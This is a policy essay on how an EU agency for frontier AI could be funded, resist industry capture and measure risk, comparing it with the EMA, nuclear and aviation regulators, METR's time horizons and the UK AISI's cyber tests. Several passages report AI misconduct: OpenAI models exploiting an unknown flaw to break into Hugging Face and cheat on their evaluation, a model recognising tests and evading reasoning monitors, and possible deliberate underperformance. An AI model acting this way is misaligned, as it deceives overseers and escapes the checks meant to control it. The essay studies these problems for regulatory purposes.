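The European Medicines Agency (EMA) depends on the pharmaceutical industry for almost all its income. The EMA's *Funding* puts its 2026 budget at €615.5 million, with about 91.5% from fees and charges and 8.2% from the EU. Its *Budget 2026* (2025) forecasts €563 million in fees, 38% more than in 2024. By contrast, the EU budget pays for nearly everything at 31 of the 43 agencies that the European Court of Auditors audits, according to its *Annual report on EU agencies for the 2024 financial year* (2025). Fees and direct contributions partly finance eight of the agencies, including EASA and ESMA.

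Fees protect an agency from politicians who might cut its budget after an unwelcome decision, but they also give it a reason to please the companies that pay them. One safeguard is to fix the fees by law, as the EU does for the EMA. A company pays the set assessment fee whatever the outcome, so it cannot offer more for a favourable opinion, and the agency cannot compete for business by charging less.

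Fixed fees do not stop the industry from bargaining over how the agency works. The US FDA has charged drug companies fees since 1992, and it negotiates review deadlines with them before Congress renews the system every five years. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who co-edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, found with colleagues in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed the data. If Carpenter is right, the deadlines that came with the fees may have influenced the FDA without any official favouring a particular company.

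The EMA also buys much of its expertise from national medicines authorities. Its scientific committee appoints teams from these authorities to assess each application, and the EMA pays them from its fees. The European Medicines Agency's *Key figures in 2025* records €234.7 million in payments to national authorities, or 39% of its revenue. This gives the EMA access to specialists across Europe whom it could not employ itself. But the authorities come to rely on the income, and would have a reason to be lenient if companies could choose among them. The committee makes that choice in the EMA's procedure, while companies that use a separate route to sell a medicine in several EU countries can pick the country that leads the assessment.

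Companies can also pay the EMA for advice on how to design their trials. An expert who approved a trial's design may be reluctant to criticise it later, when the company applies to sell the medicine. In 2019 the Ombudsman suggested that the EMA should, as far as possible, use different people to give the advice and to assess the application. That is difficult for a rare disease that only a few specialists understand. It would be difficult in AI too, where the AI Office helps developers apply the code of practice and then judges whether they comply with the law.

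An AI agency funded by an annual fee on turnover would not need to attract applications, so it would have less reason than the EMA to please its customers. However, it would have far fewer customers. If a developer that paid 40% of the fees threatened to leave the European market, the agency would risk losing that share of its fee income. Legislators could fix the agency's budget first and make the remaining companies or the EU cover any shortfall. The Indian trial of pollution auditors that Guha and colleagues cite supports this kind of indirect payment.

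### Technology lobbying in Brussels

Companies that lobby the EU declare their spending in a public register, and senior Commission officials publish their meetings with lobbyists. Two groups that campaign against corporate influence, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, regularly total the spending figures. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech takes EU lobby spending to an all time high* (2021) put the digital industry's spending at nearly €100 million a year. A later study by the two groups, summarised in Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025), gives €97 million for 2021, €113 million for 2023 and €151 million for 2025. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Meta spent the most, at €10 million.

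Marinescu (2025) reported in *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* that large technology companies had 146 official meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament in the first half of 2025. The Commission meetings averaged slightly more than one per working day.

These figures cover all digital laws, so they do not show how much companies spent on lobbying over AI. Lobbyists also declare the figures themselves. Published lists of meetings let outsiders see who has access, but not what anyone agreed. Spending rose by more than half in four years despite the register, though it might have risen faster without one.

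The two campaign groups also argue that the Digital Omnibus largely resulted from industry lobbying, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. Their claim is more plausible for the postponed rules on high-risk systems, which companies had asked the EU to delay, than for frontier AI, where developers' core duties did not change.

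### The dispute over the code of practice

The AI Act's duties for frontier models are broad, so the code of practice largely determines what developers must do. Independent experts drafted it between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from almost 1,000 participants. In April 2025 the same two campaign groups complained that the AI Office had given model developers privileged access. Developers attended dedicated workshops with the experts who led the drafting, while most other participants competed for attention in much larger meetings.

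Early drafts of the code required every developer of a systemic-risk model to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the third draft moved this risk to an optional list. Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. Under the final code, developers must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They must also consider whether a model poses other systemic risks, including to fundamental rights.

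Developers had reason to want a shorter list, but the drafters may also have decided that discrimination depends more on how a company uses a model than on the model itself. The companies did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Consulting developers separately was reasonable, because they know things about their models that nobody else does, but the Office could have published what they asked for at those workshops so that outsiders could compare the requests with the changes in the next draft.

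### How AI companies influence policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is based on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most were Americans from government, universities and think tanks, but three interviews were with people from European organisations and one with a British expert. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed interviewees a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

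| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence through academics, for example by funding research | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting facts | 9 |
| Status: officials defer to technical experts or famous executives | 7 |
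| Influence through the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting can be hard to distinguish from helpful advice. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they have the best data and where officials are likely to lose. Companies can also publish their own safety policies, which then become the starting point for regulation.

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that lobbying would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. Guha and colleagues, by contrast, worried that licensing would protect the largest developers. One economist thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

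Two interviewees independently brought up Cédric O, a former French digital minister who became a co-founding adviser to Mistral. He then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from some of the AI Act's requirements. Interviewees also described attempts to raise the compute threshold so that fewer models would face the strictest duties.

The counts show how many experts mentioned a channel but don't measure how well it worked. The study also predates enforcement of rules on general-purpose AI, so it has little evidence on the pressure an agency would face once it started investigating companies. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to measure influence more widely. They found 249 examples of what they call capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, often alongside the claim that regulation stifles innovation. But they count disputed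 readings of copyright and privacy law as capture mechanisms. A company can break the law without having influenced a regulator, so the total is not a count of captured decisions.

### Why AI oversight is more exposed

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI has all three features. With only 10–14 companies to supervise, an agency's staff would deal with the same people year after year and might later work for one of those companies.

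The difference in pay makes this worse. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed that description. Most researchers earn far less, but an EU agency still could not match what the leading developers pay. Long cooling-off periods might therefore put off the people it needs most. After two years away from frontier research, much of what a researcher knows would be out of date. The agency could instead use a shorter ban that covers only the companies an evaluator had investigated, and pay departing evaluators while it lasts.

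People also move from industry into regulation. Zenner and Koomen point to Ireland's appointment of a former Meta lobbyist as a data protection commissioner. They also warn that regulators without enough technical staff rely on outside experts who may have undisclosed ties to the companies. Banning everyone with such ties would leave very few experts on frontier models, since many academics depend on developers for funding or computing power. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for AI research, which would enlarge the pool of independent experts over time.

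The risk that AI companies will capture their regulator may be overstated. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors. It predicts that a central AI regulator would also face pressure from many other groups, including lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies whose work AI threatens. An agency limited to dangerous capabilities would have less to offer those groups than one with authority over every use of AI.

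### Evaluators who need the companies' permission

A few organisations do much of the independent testing of frontier models. One is METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. The developer usually decides which version of a model these organisations may test, for how long and with how much information about its training. An evaluator may worry that it could lose access to the next model if it publishes harsh conclusions.

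METR says it does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, but it depends on their cooperation. For its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR received confidential information about the model. It disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before publication. A company can legitimately check a report for trade secrets, but readers cannot tell whether the review also softened the conclusions.

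The code of practice only partly reduces this dependence. It calls for independent external evaluation of systemic-risk models, but exempts a developer whose model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or who has searched and found no qualified evaluator. The developer also chooses the evaluator. Under the AI Act, the Commission can appoint its own experts and demand access for them. This would remove the developer's veto, but the Commission must first open a formal evaluation.

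Evaluators also learn from a developer's staff, who may worry about losing their jobs if they speak openly. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the Act. Those protections mainly cover reports to an employer or a public authority, so they may not cover an employee who speaks to a private evaluator. Legislators could extend them to anyone who answers questions from an evaluator appointed by the regulator. Staff could then explain a model's weaknesses to that evaluator even if their employer would prefer to keep some details quiet.

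## What regulators can know about reactors, aircraft and AI models

Even an evaluator with full access to a frontier model would know less about its safety than an engineer knows about a reactor or an airliner. Nuclear and aviation regulators can estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened by breaking a design into parts and finding out how often each part fails, but nobody can yet do this for an AI model.

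### Probabilistic risk assessment at nuclear plants

The NRC uses a method called probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts take an event that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, and list the safety systems that would have to fail before the fuel overheated. They estimate how often the event happens and how likely each system is to fail, largely from the records of pumps, valves and generators at working plants. They then multiply these numbers to estimate how often the accident would happen.

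A reactor needs power to pump cooling water even after it shuts down, because its fuel keeps producing heat. This simplified example, with invented figures, follows a power cut at a plant that has two emergency generators.

| What goes wrong | How likely it is | Frequency of the sequence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses its grid connection | Once in 25 years | 0.04 a year |
| The first generator fails | 1 in 20 | 0.002 a year |
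| The second generator fails too | 1 in 20 | 0.0001 a year |
| Nobody restores power in time | 1 in 10 | 0.00001 a year |

This sequence would damage the reactor's core about once in 100,000 years. Analysts repeat the calculation for every sequence they can identify and add up the results.

The multiplication is valid only if the generators fail independently. Suppose that in one power cut in 100, a flood or contaminated fuel disables both. The chance of losing both then rises from 1 in 400 to about 1 in 80, and the sequence becomes five times as frequent. In 2011 a tsunami left the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan with only one of its 13 emergency generators working.

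In 1986 the NRC's commissioners set a goal for the people who live near a plant. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. For everyday use, NRC staff translate this into two benchmarks:

- damage to the core no more than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation;
- a large, early release of radioactivity no more than once in 100,000 years.

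The power cut in the example would use up a tenth of the core-damage allowance, or half of it if the shared cause is included. The benchmarks are goals, not legal limits, and plants must also follow conventional engineering rules. But the benchmarks help the NRC check what companies tell it. If an operator wants to keep a pump out of service for longer, the NRC can use its own risk models of American plants to calculate how much the risk would rise.

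Risk assessment has also produced overconfident results. The first full study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, appeared in 1975. The NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the Three Mile Island accident, after reviewers found that the study had understated the uncertainty of its results. Power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, and five have suffered severe core damage, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the NRC's benchmark, although the NRC supervised only the Three Mile Island reactor. Risk assessment is more dependable for finding a plant's weak points than for predicting the number of accidents.

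### Aviation's one-in-a-billion target

The FAA and EASA require a manufacturer to show that any failure likely to destroy an airliner is "extremely improbable". Their guidance puts this at a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. No single failure may have that effect, however unlikely it is.

Regulators derived the figure from accident records. Older airliners had a serious accident about once in a million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident in ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them:

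10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The choice of 100 was arbitrary, but it produced a standard that engineers can design to. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, a failure that just met the target would happen about once every 330 years.

Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is more than 114,000 years, so engineers test the components and combine the results, as nuclear analysts do. If two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in any given hour is one in ten billion. The calculation is only as accurate as its assumptions. For the 737 MAX, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a fault much faster than some of them did.

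An aviation regulator approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Every aircraft of that type must match the approved design, and the manufacturer needs permission for significant changes. Evidence about one aircraft therefore applies to thousands of others. After a crash, investigators recover the flight recorders, and the regulator can order the same repair across the fleet.

Software is an exception to the numerical approach. It does not wear out, so engineers have no failure rate to look up. Regulators instead require stricter development checks for more critical software. At the strictest level, the manufacturer has to trace the code back to written requirements and test every decision in it. These checks are the closest aviation comes to regulating something like AI, but they would not work for a large language model, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers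 learned in training and nobody wrote requirements for them.

### Failure modes, thresholds and incident data in AI

AI regulators lack most of what makes these calculations possible.

| | Reactors and airliners | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | Long lists that engineers broadly agree on | Partial lists that grow as models gain abilities |
| Numerical threshold | Maximum frequency of an accident | Amount of training computation |
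| Design | Fixed for years, with reviewed changes | New versions every few months |
| Incident data | Decades of mandatory reports | A few years of patchy reports |
| Tests | Physical behaviour carries over into use | Behaviour can change with the wording, the tools or the setting |

The AI Act's compute threshold determines which developers have extra duties, but not how much risk is acceptable. Developers publish thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. These describe what a model can do, but a regulator would still have to estimate how often someone would use it to cause harm.

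Testing alone cannot fill this gap in regulators' knowledge. If a model behaves safely in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. It therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a rate below one in 1,000, and about three million to support a rate below one in a million. Even at one in a million, a service that handled a billion requests a day could fail 1,000 times a day.

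Aviation engineers avoid this problem by multiplying the failure rates of separate components. An AI developer might try the same with layers of safeguards, such as a model that refuses dangerous requests, a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and staff who review suspicious accounts. But a cleverly worded request might fool both the model and the filter, just as one flood can disable two generators. Nobody has enough data to say how often that would happen.

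Deliberate misuse is a further difficulty, because generators fail by chance but an attacker searches for a wording that gets past a model's safeguards and can then reuse or share it. Sabotage poses the same problem for the NRC, which defines the attackers that a plant must be able to withstand, including their weapons and training, rather than calculating the probability of an attack. Mock attackers test the plant's guards at least once every three years.

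An AI regulator could likewise test a model's safeguards against an attacker with a specified level of skill, budget and time. Two competent teams should reach similar results on this test, which they could not do if they were assessing compliance with a vague duty to reduce risk. The test would not cover a model that acts dangerously without an attacker, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face.

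### How precisely evaluators can measure capability

The best-known measure of AI capability is METR's time horizon. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks by November 2026 and were doubling about every 3.6 months.

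METR needed harder tasks because models had nearly exhausted the old ones. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the set contained few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long people would need for them. Measuring those times properly takes a lot of work, since two specialists who each attempt 50 tasks of 32 hours need 3,200 hours in total.

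Outside analysts trust the trend in AI time horizons more than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

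Time horizons are also an uneven unit. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

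Benchmarks may also exaggerate what models do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their staff's use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies did not measure their work in the same way as METR, so part of the gap may come from the difference in method. A regulator would still get very different estimates for the same models depending on which data it used.

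Open-ended work is hardest to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results may be reassuring, but they depend on human judgement, because a computer cannot check such work as it can check code. Some of the abilities that worry regulators most, such as planning a long campaign of attacks, are also open-ended.

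### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a wing bends the same way under a given load in a laboratory as in the air. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports increased signs that the model could tell when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

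A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer in the results than it is. It could also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose. A successful attack in a test proves that the model can carry one out, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may not have got the model's best effort.

Models can cheat on tests as well. According to Stan, the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face did so to cheat on their own evaluation. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. If OpenAI had not noticed, it might have credited the models with solving the problems it had set.

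Car regulators have had a similar experience. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected the official emissions test and limited pollution only during the test. Researchers found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring exhaust on the road, and the EU later added road tests to its approval procedure. An AI regulator could compare a developer's test results with records of how its models behave for real users. The cause of a discrepancy would be harder to find, because nobody wrote code for GPT-6.2 Astra to detect tests, as Volkswagen's engineers did for its cars.

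### Staff, pay and the scientific panel

Because the tools for measuring AI models are so weak, an AI regulator needs many good specialists, and the AI Office has few. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a September 2026 New York Times article that put the Office's safety unit at about 40 people.

| Body | Approximate staff | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | 2,800 (2025) | Reactors and other uses of radioactive material |
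| FAA | 45,000, of whom over 7,000 work on safety | Most of the others run air traffic control |
| EASA | 800 | Aircraft, airlines and other aviation safety |
| AI Office safety unit | 40 | Frontier AI models |

The older agencies oversee far more companies and sites, so the staff totals exaggerate the difference. Zenner and Koomen count 10–14 companies, which gives the AI Office three or four safety specialists for each. They would want about ten per company. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item, reported that eight think tanks had asked the Commission to expand the team to 160 by 2030. AI Founders expects enforcement to depend on complaints until the team grows.

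The AI Office began with formal requests for information, sending the first on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Such requests require fewer specialists than testing models does, but developers can report only what they have chosen to measure.

Pay makes recruitment difficult. The Office has hired many technical specialists as contract agents, who normally have to leave the Commission after six years and whose basic salary starts at a little over €4,000 a month, before allowances. The Commission advertised the much more senior post of lead scientific adviser at €13,500 to €15,000 a month. EU staff pay a fairly low EU tax instead of national income tax, but a frontier developer can still offer several times as much.

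The AI Act's scientific panel is supposed to supply some of the missing expertise. It has up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. They alert the Office to risky models and help it develop ways to test them. They can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer but cannot demand it themselves. The Commission may also appoint panel members to evaluate a model.

The panel could improve the Office's judgements and make them harder for companies to dismiss. But its members have other jobs, and a model evaluation can take weeks of full-time work with specialised software. The Office also needs enough experts of its own to choose the right questions and understand the answers.

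### Thirteen doublings while an agency is set up

If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double about 13 times in the four years AMLA needs to become fully operational. This illustrates how slowly institutions develop compared with the technology. It is not a forecast, and the result depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Doublings in four years | Increase in task length |
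|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 13.3 | About 10,000-fold |
| 7 months, close to the trend for 2019–2025 | 6.9 | About 115-fold |
| 12 months | 4 | 16-fold |

A 10,000-fold increase from 27 hours would extend the horizon to tasks that take one person about 140 working years. Nobody could measure this by timing people, and the trend may well slow down long before then. Naam argues that horizons in real work have grown much more slowly, but even one doubling a year would raise the horizon from 27 hours to about 11 working weeks.

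Legislators therefore cannot write detailed tests into an agency's founding law and expect them to be useful when it opens. The law can specify who must give the agency access, and let the agency choose and replace the tests. The EU could also hire evaluators for the AI Office now and transfer them to the agency later, rather than lose time by waiting for it to open.

### The UK AI Security Institute

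The UK has shown that a government can build this expertise quickly. It founded the AI Security Institute (AISI), originally called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. By 2025 AISI had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. It recruited senior people from the companies it tests, including Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researcher who became its chief scientist.

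AISI pays technical staff a special allowance on top of normal civil service pay. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered total pay of between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. Leading developers pay much more, but AISI can also offer large amounts of computing power, early access to unreleased models and work in the public interest.

In December 2026 AISI published the results of its hardest cyber test so far. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber defence body, reviewed the design. Earlier test networks contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but Zero Energy had "no intentionally planted route to compromise" (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

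Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks. The paper also reports that no model had completed an attack on AISI's small, weakly defended network until April.

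AISI established that the models could break into a fairly well-secured network without human help, which it considers consistent with OpenAI's own "Critical" rating. A regulator that had to rely on OpenAI's word could not have confirmed this. The test does not show how easily a criminal could do the same, because OpenAI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

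AISI took five months to design, build and secure its Zero Energy test, and models beat it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer". At METR's doubling rate, models' time horizons would grow about 2.6-fold in five months, so even a well-staffed team's test can be too easy by the time it is ready.

According to Constantin, AISI had four days in mid-November to test GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI launched it. Developers give AISI this access voluntarily and could stop. The AI Office, by contrast, has a legal right to demand access but few people who could use it. AISI built its expertise within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, without being an independent agency. The EU could build similar expertise inside the Commission, although expert findings would not by themselves protect a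 decision from political pressure.

### How the first nuclear and aviation regulators managed

Nuclear and aviation regulators also began with little knowledge. In 1950, advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission could not calculate the chance of a reactor accident, so they used a rule of thumb for how far away people should live:

distance in miles = 0.01 × √(reactor's thermal power in kilowatts)

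An early rule on reactor siting would require about 17 miles of distance around a modern reactor with a thermal power of three million kilowatts. The rule assumed that an accident could happen and used distance to limit the number of victims. As reactors grew larger, officials accepted strong containment buildings in place of some of the distance. Rasmussen's risk study came 25 years after the rule.

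Aircraft designers learned partly from disasters. Two British Comet jets broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators put a Comet fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate thousands of flights, until the metal cracked from fatigue. Fatigue testing then became a normal part of aircraft design.

An AI regulator could also start with precautions that do not require knowing how likely an accident is. It could require developers to test models in environments they cannot break out of, to release powerful models in stages, and to be able to shut them down quickly. Developers would have to spend time and money following these rules, and some might prove unnecessary, as the 17 miles did. But the regulator could check whether a company had followed them even while experts disagreed about the risk.

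The early regulators had more time to learn. A reactor takes years to build and stays in one place, while anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. Engineers could apply what they learned from the Comet to the next airliner, because metal fatigue works the same way in both. AI evaluators can run a test in days instead of years, but their results go out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, and a regulator who had relied on that result would have badly underestimated GPT-6 Astra.
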